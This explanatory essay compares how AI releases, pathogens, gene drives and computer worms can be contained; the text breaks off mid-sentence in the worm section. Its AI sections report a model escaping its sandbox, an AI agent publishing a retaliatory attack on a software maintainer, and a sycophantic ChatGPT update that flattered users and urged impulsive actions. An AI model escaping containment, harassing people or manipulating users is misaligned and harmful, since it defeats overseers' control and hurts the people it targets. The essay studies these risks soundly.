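# Deciding when the effects of an AI capability cannot be contained

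## What does it mean for the effects of an AI capability to be beyond containment?

General-purpose AI models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then carry out many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions in biology or operating a computer. Some of these abilities can do harm, through misuse or malfunction, and someone then has to respond. For example, a provider might withdraw the model, a network operator might disconnect a machine, or a health service might treat the injured. Containment means responding in time to limit how far something spreads or how much harm it does. An effect of an AI capability is uncontainable when no available response can stop or repair it before severe harm occurs.

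AI developers also use "containment" in a narrower sense, to mean isolating a model inside a laboratory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives "contain models in sandboxed environments" as the rule for the research stage. A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment that limits what a model can reach while it runs code. This isolation can fail. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox and that the company had paused frontier training efforts. The broader sense of containment concerns effects in the world outside the sandbox, whether a model got there by release, theft or escape.

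### Weights and the forms of release

A developer's options for dealing with a harmful model depend heavily on who holds its weights. Weights are the numerical strengths of the connections between a model's simple processing units, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a set of files, though, and copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model.

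A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send it requests and get answers back, so the provider can monitor, change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Between complete secrecy and complete openness Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described a scale of six levels, which includes staged release to gradually larger groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023) divided downloading into a gated form, where the developer decides who may have the weights, and an ungated one. Bengio and colleagues give examples for most of these steps, and what the developer can still do about a fault differs sharply from one to the next:

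| Form of release | What people outside the developer get | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | Change or delete every copy |
| Hosted application | Use through an app or website | Midjourney v7 | Monitor, change or withdraw the model for everyone |
| Programming interface (API) | Use from within their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | The same |
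| API with fine-tuning | Further training of the model for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The same, customers' variants included |
| Gated download | The weights, for approved applicants | | Choose the recipients beforehand |
| Open-weight | The weights, for anyone | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Publish a corrected version and hope people adopt it |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | | The same |

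The biggest change in the table comes when people can download the model. Until then the developer can cut off access, but afterwards it has at most a licence and some influence. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists losing the ability to monitor and revoke access among the reasons developers give for keeping components closed. The paper also distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can use in practice. A very large open-weight model is available to everyone, but only those with the machines to run it can use it. This slows the model's spread but doesn't allow anyone to withdraw it.

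Developers knew early on that hosting a model would let them cut off access to it. OpenAI told the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, that it released GPT-3 through an API in 2020 because selling access would help pay for its research and hosting the model would make it easier to respond to misuse the company could not predict. Either reason would have favored an API, so the choice alone is weak evidence of how much weight safety carried.

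### Capabilities and thresholds

A capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, when its abilities are fully drawn out. Everyday behaviour can understate those abilities. For example, a chatbot that refuses to write malicious code may write it quite well once someone trains away the refusal, or gives the model better tools and more computing time per answer.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stricter safeguards are required. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in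 its Preparedness Framework, and that it applied its strictest security rules to work on the model. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, and the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

A threshold measures ability, which only partly determines whether a model's effects can be contained. If two models are equally skilled at attacking computers, but one is hosted and the other is stored on thousands of private hard drives, the people who have to respond will have very different options.

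### The model, its activity and its consequences

When a capability causes trouble, someone may need to contain the model, its activity, or its consequences. Containing the model means withdrawing every copy of it, containing its activity means stopping the copies that are running, and containing its consequences means halting or repairing the harm. Discussions of AI risk often treat these as the same thing, but any one of them can fail while the others succeed.

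In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. OctoAI, a company that rents out access to models, had already put it on its own servers and did the missing testing itself, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. DeepInfra, another such company, still lists the smaller version on its *WizardLM-2-7B* page, which also advertises the much newer GLM-5.1. Within hours of the release, Microsoft could no longer recall the model in the sense of ending access everywhere. Yet each hosting company could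 still switch off the copies on its own machines, and the worry was offensive text, which does limited damage per copy.

*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, argues for releasing models in tiers according to demonstrated safety. It says of open-weight models that "once released, they cannot be contained". This is true of the copies, but it does not follow that nobody can contain what people do with them. The Centre also notes that widespread catastrophic misuse had not yet happened, but warns against mistaking its absence for safety.

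In a stranger case of activity escaping control, an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by taking actions on a computer with little supervision) offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, in February 2026. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer's own account, puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without its operator's direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was only posing as an agent. The anonymous operator later said they had switched between models from several providers, so that no company saw everything the agent was doing. Each provider could still cut off access to the models it hosted, but nobody both knew about the problem and could reach the machine. The attack came eight hours into a 59-hour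 stretch of activity, and the operator let the agent run for six more days before coming forward.

The damage stayed small. The maintainer recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and spent hours that same day on a public reply. The Shamblog credits this preparation and adds that "the next thousand people won't be ready", which seems fair. The consequences were containable for this target, but that doesn't mean they would be for others.

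### The GPT-4o rollback

Consequences can also outlast both the model and its activity. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users to please them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written outside the company, also describes harmful endorsements.

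OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of every conversation, and this quickly reduced the fault. On Monday they began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days from the first affected user to the full withdrawal, and OpenAI took more than half of that time to recognise the problem.

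Each of these steps depended on OpenAI hosting the model. If OpenAI had published the same faulty update as open weights, it would have received no usage data from copies on private computers, though it could still have learned of the fault from complaints. It would then have had to write a correction, ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take down the faulty version, and persuade every hosting company and private user to replace it. It would also have had to find the products that other developers had already built with the flawed weights. Sunday night's quick fix would have been impossible, because whoever runs a copy writes its system prompt. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that takedowns by the big sites are a real obstacle for casual users, but takedowns do not stop a motivated person from finding or keeping a copy.

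However, hosting spread the fault as efficiently as it later spread the fix. An open-weight update reaches only the people who choose to install it, and those who dislike it can keep the older version. With open weights, sycophancy, which few people would go out of their way to preserve, might have spread more slowly and affected fewer people, but lasted much longer. Open weights look worse when the fault is something malicious users want, because the people most likely to keep the old copy are then the ones who would misuse it.

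The rollback withdrew the version and ended the behaviour, but it would not have helped a user who had already acted on the model's encouragement over the weekend, for example by sending an angry letter of resignation. OpenAI gave no count of such cases.

### Severe, irreversible and widespread effects

An effect can be severe and still be containable. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records. Bengio and colleagues list the established responses: dividing networks into segments so that staff can isolate the infected part, and restoring systems from offline backups without paying a ransom. If these work within hours, the hospital has contained a severe attack. A contained attack can still cause irremediable harm, which no feasible measure can repair, such as the death of a patient during the outage.

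Irreversibility is also different from being beyond containment. The release of WizardLM 2 was irreversible, but as far as the record shows, nothing severe came of it. A reversible failure can also be uncontainable. Engineers may fully restore a power grid after three weeks, but if people froze to death in the first week, no response came in time to prevent those deaths.

Wide reach also doesn't by itself mean that effects can't be contained. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on a service that 500 million people were using each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and reversed the update in about a day once it decided to.

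### Why the answer changes over time

Whether an effect can be contained depends on the speed and reach of the response available. Response time runs from the start of spread until an effective countermeasure is in place, including the time people need to notice a problem and agree on what to do. Reach is the share of the copies, machines or victims that the response can affect. A response can do well on one measure and fail on the other. For example, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but the system covers only the company's own research infrastructure and could not affect a copy on someone else's computer.

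Losing one kind of control makes the others more important. If nobody can recall a model that helps design dangerous organisms, companies that make custom DNA can still screen orders, and health authorities can still trace contacts and use stockpiled medicine. The effect becomes uncontainable only when these controls also fail or come too late.

The effects of the same capability can be containable one year and not the next. For example, while only hosted models can find exploitable flaws in common software, providers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Once an open-weight model can find the same flaws, closing accounts no longer cuts off everyone who has the ability, and defenders have to repair the flaws before attackers use them.

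Effects that can't be contained could also become containable again if AI tools let defenders find and repair software flaws faster than attackers can use them. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws on behalf of defenders, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025. It is less clear how far anyone should count on defensive measures to restore containment. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that such measures, from incident response to public education, work against harms from AI. They rated procedures for responding to cyberattacks as relatively mature and the automatic detection of AI-generated content as at an early stage.

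## How does biosecurity judge whether an organism can be contained?

Biologists were deciding which organisms they could safely handle or release long before AI developers wrote capability thresholds, and real outbreaks have tested their judgement. The work is split between biosafety, which deals with accidents, and biosecurity, which deals with theft and misuse. Here too, "containment" has a narrower sense, keeping a virus behind a laboratory's sealed doors and air filters, and a broader one, cutting off transmission after the virus has reached the public. An organism can be easy to contain in one sense and very hard in the other. HIV, for example, doesn't travel through the air, so a laboratory can keep it in with fairly ordinary precautions, but it has spread to every part of the world.

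### Keeping an organism inside

Laboratories sort organisms into four risk groups. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* lists factors that include how ill the organism makes people, how it spreads, which hosts it can infect, and whether effective vaccines and treatments exist. Organisms in group 2 rarely kill. Those in group 3 can cause serious or lethal disease, but doctors may be able to prevent or treat it. Those in group 4 cause lethal diseases that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. Because the grouping depends partly on available vaccines and treatments, two viruses that are equally deadly without treatment can be in different groups if a drug works against only one of them. A new vaccine could also change an organism's group.

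Biosafety levels, which also run from 1 to 4, describe the laboratory. At level 2, according to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*, staff have specific training, restrict access while they work, and do anything likely to splash or create a fine spray inside a safety cabinet. At level 4, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* asks staff to start from the risk of the particular job rather than put every group 3 organism in a level 3 laboratory. That risk depends on the procedure and the staff's competence as well as the organism. Spinning large volumes of a moderately dangerous bacterium in a centrifuge can put more people at risk than examining a killed sample of a deadly one.

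### Contained use and deliberate release

European law treats work with modified organisms differently depending on whether people try to contain them. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, which means any activity that uses specific measures to limit their contact with the public and the environment. The laboratory assesses the risk and assigns the work to one of four classes, each with its own level of containment. If it is unsure which class applies, it must use the stricter measures until it has enough evidence, and the regulator's agreement, to relax them. Work in the two highest-risk classes can't begin without the regulator's consent. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside the laboratory, an emergency plan must be in place before work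 starts, and the public must be able to read about it.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) defines "deliberate release" as intentionally introducing a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures. The Belgian Biosafety Server lists field trials of modified plants, some clinical trials and commercial cultivation as examples. The same organism can count as contained or released, depending on how people handle it.

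In the preamble to the 2001 directive, lawmakers explained that they were cautious because living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and the effects may be irreversible. They settled on a rule that developers reduce containment and enlarge the release step by step, taking each step only if the results of the earlier ones indicate that they can. They also called for a search for ways to retrieve organisms in the event of severe risk, which suggests that they thought there were few.

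The step-by-step rule makes sense for a crop that stays roughly where farmers plant it, because a small trial then has small effects. It gives much less protection if even the smallest trial could start a spread that nobody can stop.

### The escape from Pirbright

In August 2007 cattle on a farm in Surrey, in southern England, fell ill with foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle, pigs and sheep. The strain dated from the 1960s and no longer circulated in animals. A publicly funded research institute and the vaccine company Merial were both working with it in laboratories at nearby Pirbright. Government investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains on the site, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil onto the roads. Physical containment failed even though the site worked under the strictest category of British rules for animal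 viruses.

The response eventually contained the outbreak. Officials banned the movement of livestock, and vets killed the animals on infected farms and looked for further cases nearby. In early September officials lifted restrictions because they believed the outbreak was over, but new cases appeared within days. In total, the virus reached eight farms. In 2001 the same disease had spread through livestock markets before anyone noticed it. It reached about 2,000 farms, and the authorities had more than six million animals slaughtered. Officials in 2007 had the experience of 2001 to draw on, but much of the difference came from how far the disease had spread before anyone responded.

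### Why a less contagious disease can be harder to stop

Epidemiologists usually start with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case produces. Its initial value, R0, applies before anyone is immune or has taken countermeasures. An outbreak grows if the reproduction number is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1.

The SARS epidemic of 2003 killed at least 800 people before health services contained it. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Fraser, Riley and colleagues argued that a second number matters about as much. This number, θ (theta), is the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, whether they develop them later or never do. Health workers mostly find cases by their symptoms, so they generally cannot act before this transmission happens.

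Suppose they isolate people as soon as symptoms appear, and that isolation prevents a fraction ε (epsilon) of the infections those people would otherwise go on to cause. A share of 1 − θ of all transmission comes after symptoms, and isolation removes a fraction ε of that share. The reproduction number under isolation is then:

R = R0[1 − ε(1 − θ)]

Isolation alone controls the outbreak if R is below 1. Suppose isolation is 80% effective (ε = 0.8) against two invented diseases. With the more contagious one, each patient infects three others (R0 = 3), and 10% of this transmission happens before symptoms (θ = 0.1). That makes 0.3 infections before symptoms and 2.7 after. Isolation cuts the 2.7 to 0.54, so R is 0.84 and the outbreak shrinks. With the less contagious one, each patient infects two others (R0 = 2), but 40% of this transmission happens before symptoms (θ = 0.4). That makes 0.8 before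 and 1.2 after. Isolation cuts the 1.2 to 0.24, so R is 1.04 and the outbreak grows.

The less contagious disease escapes because isolation cannot prevent the 0.8 infections that each person causes, on average, before symptoms appear. If each outbreak has 100 cases when isolation begins, then ten rounds of transmission later the more contagious disease produces about 17 new cases per round and the less contagious one about 148. But raising the effectiveness of isolation from 80% to 84% would bring the less contagious disease just under control. With perfect isolation, the condition becomes θ < 1/R0, which means that each person must infect fewer than one other, on average, before symptoms appear. If they infect more than that, isolating the sick is not enough, and health workers also have to trace and quarantine patients' contacts.

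Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four viruses from published studies:

| Disease | R0 | θ | What their model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | Effective isolation of patients is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | Isolation works if health workers also trace contacts |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30 to 50% | Very hard to control, even with 90% quarantine and contact tracing |
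| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | Changes in patients' behaviour and contact tracing would have done little early on |

Smallpox is much easier to control than HIV, even though it has a higher R0, because people with smallpox develop an obvious rash at about the time they become infectious. People with HIV can pass it on for years before they fall ill.

The verdict on influenza needs some care because the upper limit of 21 for R0 comes from one outbreak at a boys' boarding school in 1978, and Fraser and colleagues gave no lower limit. If R0 were 1.5 and θ were 0.4, isolation that was 80% effective would bring the reproduction number down to 0.78. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* also suggests that influenza can usually be contained when R0 is low. In its simulations, an escaped virus with an R0 below 1.5 caused an epidemic less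 than 10% of the time with contact tracing, household quarantine and the closure of 90% of schools within 30 km. Most of the failures happened because the simulated authorities didn't notice the escape. When they noticed in time, they nearly always contained the virus, typically after only three infections.

Influenza's speed is the other reason it is hard to contain. Fraser and colleagues estimate the time cases take to double early in an outbreak as roughly ln(2) × Tg/(R0 − 1), where Tg is the average time between one infection and the next. If R0 is 2 and Tg is three days, cases double about every two days. If Tg is ten days, they double about once a week. In the week a health service might need to react, cases would grow about tenfold in the faster outbreak and double in the slower one. Computer worms can spread much faster than either outbreak.

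Delays in isolating patients also make an outbreak harder to contain. If someone with a fever stays at work for two days, isolation can't prevent the infections they cause in that time, just as it can't prevent those caused by someone without symptoms. Where there are delays, Fraser and colleagues therefore redefine θ as the share of transmission that happens before isolation. SARS could be contained despite some delay, because the amount of virus in patients seems to have peaked five to ten days after they fell ill. Health services in Hong Kong contained the outbreak even though patients were still waiting two days or more to enter hospital.

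The model also assumes that any two people in a community are equally likely to meet. In reality a few people cause a large share of infections, which makes containment easier if health workers find those people early and harder if they don't.

COVID-19 later supported the main argument. The virus that causes it is closely related to the 2003 virus, but it has killed millions of people and still circulates. In a 2026 review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues give transmission by people without symptoms as a key reason. They also show how much the two numbers leave out. Mass testing can find infected people who feel well, so a high θ matters less where tests are plentiful. Contact tracing may work with fifty cases but fail with five thousand. An outbreak can be controllable in a rich country but not in a poor one, and then return to the rich one.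 Parag, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, disputes the common assumption that a larger reproduction number means a less controllable outbreak.

Thompson and colleagues add that officials have to decide what "under control" means. They may aim to eliminate the disease from an area, as with outbreaks of Ebola. They may settle for keeping the reproduction number below 1, as the British government did with mpox in 2022 and 2023 when it judged elimination impossible in the time available. Or they may aim only to keep severe cases below what hospitals can manage, as many COVID-19 lockdowns did. By that standard, vaccination may have brought COVID-19 under control in many countries, even though nobody expects to eliminate the virus.

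### Gene drives

Epidemiologists usually estimate R0 and θ after people start falling ill. For a few organisms, biologists have tried to judge beforehand whether containment was possible.

A modified animal normally passes a new gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that more than half of them inherit. Drives that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR contain instructions for a molecular cutter. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent, the cutter breaks the matching stretch of DNA from the other parent, and the cell often repairs the break by copying the drive into it. Most of the animal's offspring then inherit the drive. A self-sustaining drive repeats this in every generation, with no further releases of modified animals. Researchers hope to use such drives to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria.

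Some scientists expected natural resistance to stop these drives in the wild. Cells sometimes repair the break imperfectly, leaving a sequence that the cutter no longer recognises, and some wild animals already have such sequences. Noble, Adlam and colleagues tested this with mathematical models in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (2018). A rare drive tends to spread if f(1 + P) is above 1, where P is the probability that the cell copies the drive and f is the fitness of the animals that carry it, relative to wild ones. The expression works much like R0 for a disease. For a drive that copies itself half the time and reduces its carriers' fitness by 10%, it equals 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Experimenters had mostly measured P at between 0.37 and 0.99, and even a drive at the bottom of that range would tend to spread if it reduced fitness by less than about 27%.

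The simulations of small releases were more worrying, because releasing ten animals nearly guaranteed that the drive would take hold. In five linked populations of 100 animals each, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to escape the release site even with only one migrant every two generations. Resistance kept the drive from reaching every animal, but more than half of the population had to be resistant from the start to hold the drive's average peak below 10%. A survey of wild flour beetles had found average resistance of roughly 10%.

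This undermines the step-by-step rule in European law, since a trial on an island could turn out to be the full release. Noble and colleagues concluded that self-sustaining drives suit projects that aim to change a whole species, such as malaria prevention. They left local ecology out of the model and studied drives that alter a population. A drive that shrinks a population might die out before it reached another population.

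Later experiments give little reason to count on resistance to stop a gene drive. *Long-term stability and performance of Cas9/guide RNA-based gene drives in anopheline mosquitoes* reports cage trials in which one drive reached every mosquito in three cages within three generations. The drive was still present after two years and 35 generations, and the researchers found no resistant insects. However, half of the males carried the drive at the start, so the trials are better evidence that a drive can last than that a few escaped insects could start one.

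Several of the same scientists then designed a drive that eventually stops spreading. In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, Noble, Min and colleagues (2019) split the drive into a chain of parts. In a three-part chain, C helps B to spread, and B helps A, which carries the useful trait, but nothing helps C. Natural selection gradually removes C, after which B stops spreading and disappears, followed by A. They modelled five populations in a row, with about 1% of animals moving between neighbours. A self-sustaining drive took over almost completely in all five. The daisy-chain drive nearly took over the first population, peaked at about 80% in the second and 20% in the third, and hardly appeared in the rest. This limits the spread, but if the second population lived in a country that had refused the release, most of its animals could still end up with the trait.

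It is less certain whether such drives will work in practice. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, an assessment of European rules for modified insects, still described daisy-chain drives as theoretical. According to *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito*, field teams already use some other self-limiting methods, but nobody has yet released a self-sustaining drive into a wild population. The self-limiting methods in use need repeated releases of very large numbers of mosquitoes, which is hardly practical across rural sub-Saharan Africa. A self-sustaining drive would be cheap there because it would keep spreading without repeated releases, which would also make it hard to contain.

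Researchers have also looked for a way to turn a gene drive off. *Gene drives*, a review of malaria control, describes a second piece of DNA that disabled the cutter in fruit flies with more than 99% efficiency within ten generations. The disabled drive stayed in the flies' genome. This method could stop a drive from spreading further, but the second piece of DNA would also have to spread through the wild population, and it would not return that population to its earlier state.

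### Mirror life

The most sweeping judgement of this kind concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all such molecules would be reversed. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues recommended in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody create one. Some of them had previously had the long-term goal of creating one, and Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported.

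Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could find food in nature and inside animals, because ordinary *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and such nutrients are common in both places. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist being broken down for inspection and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally kills them. If it failed to recognise mirror bacteria, they might multiply until the host died. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

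They then considered possible responses. Chemists could make mirror antibiotics, and breeders could develop resistant crops, but nobody could deploy these throughout the world's soils, oceans and wild animals. A laboratory could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. Someone else could also remove it deliberately, which would be fairly easy compared with building the first mirror bacterium.

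The case against creating mirror bacteria is inferred entirely from mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues call their own analysis "necessarily uncertain". The weakest step is probably the claim that mirror bacteria could grow in the wild. Adamala and colleagues accept that these bacteria would be worse at obtaining many common nutrients, and if this kept them from multiplying outside the laboratory, most of the danger would disappear. The argument about countermeasures looks stronger, because it doesn't depend on exactly how deadly the bacteria are. The benefits of mirror bacteria are small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. That makes the recommendation much easier to accept than a ban on gene drives, because gene drives might save many people from malaria.

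Since then, the debate has largely been about how soon mirror life could be created and which research to restrict. Adamala and colleagues estimated that it was at least a decade away. Two of them later gave 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50. They want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but to leave research on individual mirror molecules unrestricted. NTI's *Risky Business* calls on scientists and security experts to define which advances would bring mirror life uncomfortably close. Each component has legitimate uses, so the limit has to be set somewhere in a series of steps that are harmless on their own.

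### Rules for high-risk research

Governments face a similar problem with research that could make existing pathogens more dangerous. In the United States, an executive order of May 2025 required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had replaced the previous oversight policy. The order covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that produces at least one of several listed results, such as making an agent easier to transmit, widening the range of hosts it can infect, helping it evade detection, immunity or treatment, or recreating an extinct agent. Most of the listed results would make an outbreak harder to control, even if they did not make the disease more severe.

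*The Microbiologist* reported that WHO's updated guidance calls for a biosafety committee at each institution, under national supervision, and encourages countries to match their controls to the risk. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* covers technology and information as well as biological samples. Coverage of technology and information matters more now that AI models can help people with laboratory work.

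Across these cases biologists look at roughly the same properties, but they can't measure all of them in advance. For a new disease, Fraser and colleagues expected reliable estimates of R0 and θ only from the first few hundred infections. The organism is already spreading by then, so there is good reason to apply the stricter safeguards when in doubt.

| Property | What it decides | Where the evidence comes from |
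|---|---|---|
| Ability to reproduce and spread unaided | Whether a small release stays small | Cage trials and models for gene drives, early cases for a disease |
| Share of spread before detection | How much of the spread a response can reach | Contact tracing, and tests of when patients shed the pathogen |
| Time from one infection to the next | How quickly a response has to work | Early cases |
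| Range of hosts and links between populations | How large an area a response has to cover | Laboratory infections and studies of wild populations |
| Treatments and other countermeasures | Whether anyone can limit the harm at the scale of the spread | Laboratory and clinical tests, stockpiles and plans for distribution |
| Ease of removing safeguards or repeating the work | Whether precautions in one laboratory are enough | Analysis of the design before anyone builds it |

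## What decided whether computer worms could be stopped?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another across a network, without anyone having to open a file or click a link. Worms spread enough like diseases that researchers describe both with the same mathematics, but worms are much easier to measure. Researchers can watch blocks of internet addresses that no machine uses and count the infected computers that probe them in search of machines to infect. These measurements show how long defenders had to respond, sometimes almost to the second, and what their response achieved.

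### Containment, eradication and recovery

A security team's response to an attack includes containment, eradication and recovery. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident". Eradication means removing what the attacker left behind and closing the way in, for example by deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and fixing the flaw that let the attacker in. Recovery means returning systems to normal operation, often from clean backups, and checking that they work.

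A hospital that unplugs an infected computer has contained the worm on that machine. The worm is still there, so the hospital hasn't eradicated it, and staff still can't open their files, so the hospital hasn't recovered.

By NIST's definition, an attack can be contained even after the company has lost everything that mattered. For a worm, the important factor is how far it has spread when containment begins. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software isolate infected machines automatically, and authorising internet providers to block some attacks without asking first. They also warn against delaying containment to watch an attacker, who may break into other systems in the meantime.

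### How a worm grows

The simplest model of a worm is a single equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

N is the number of machines with the flaw that the worm exploits, and I is the number infected so far. The contact rate β is the number of machines that each infected machine would infect per hour or minute if no others had the worm yet. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected. At first this is close to 1, and the worm grows exponentially. Growth slows later because more attempts reach machines that are already infected. The equation assumes that nobody cleans or disconnects any machines.

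Starting from one infected machine, the worm reaches a tenth of the N vulnerable machines in about ln(N/9)/β, or log₂(N/9) doublings. Having ten times as many vulnerable machines therefore adds only 3.3 doublings.

Code Red and Slammer, two worms that attacked Microsoft server software, spread at very different speeds. On 19 July 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and claffy, *Code-Red*, 2002). On 25 January 2003, Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). Moore, Paxson and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines, which they regard as a minimum.

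| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Published doubling time | About 37 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
| Doublings from one machine to a tenth of the total | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Time this takes | 9.4 hours | 1.8 minutes |
| The same time, from the fitted growth rate | 6.6 hours | 80 seconds |
| How long a patch had been available | 23 days | About six months |

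The two estimates of time differ because the published doubling times seem too long. The Slammer researchers estimated that each infected machine initially infected about seven others a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds, and treated this as the doubling time. But each new victim starts infecting others at once, so under the growth equation the total doubles in ln 2, or 69%, of that time, which is about six seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, fits the early data with a similar rate of 6.7 a minute. Code Red's 37 minutes appears to have the same problem, since its measured growth fits a rate of 1.6 new victims an hour for each infected machine, or one every 37.5 minutes. The correction shortens both doubling times by about a third, and Slammer remains roughly 300 times as fast as Code Red.

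Because of this difference, no human response could have stopped Slammer's spread. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking its traffic. The traffic was unusually easy to block because it was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. If Slammer had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. But the worm had already infected almost every machine it could, so the blocking only relieved the overloaded networks.

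Slammer's speed also removed a protection for less popular software. Attackers had seen little point in aiming a randomly spreading worm at fewer than about 20,000 machines, because the worm would take too long to find them. The researchers estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect that many in under an hour.

Slammer's damage was limited mainly because its author had not included any destructive code. The flood of traffic alone led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. The way Code Red was written also helped defenders. A programming mistake made the first version spread slowly, which gave researchers a week to study it before a corrected version appeared. The corrected version stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking a White House website.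 When it started spreading again on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 addresses in a day.

### How quickly defenders would have to react

After Code Red, Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied what it would take to contain such a worm, and published the results in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines and varied the reaction time, the blocking method and the share of the network taking part. Reaction time included detecting the worm, telling every participant and switching on the block. They counted infections after 24 hours because they expected specialists to need at least that long to develop and distribute a cure.

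Chance matters a great deal early in an outbreak, because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines quickly can infect many more in the same time. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but in the worst 5% of runs it had infected more than 80%. The researchers therefore looked for reaction times that would contain the worm in 95 out of 100 outbreaks.

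They compared two methods of blocking. With address blocking, defenders refuse all traffic from machines they know to be infected. With content filtering, they identify a pattern in the worm itself and discard any traffic that contains it. A slide from CAIDA, the internet measurement group in San Diego where Moore and Shannon worked, adds the figures for holding a worm like Code Red to 10%. If every network takes part, the longest reaction times that still work are:

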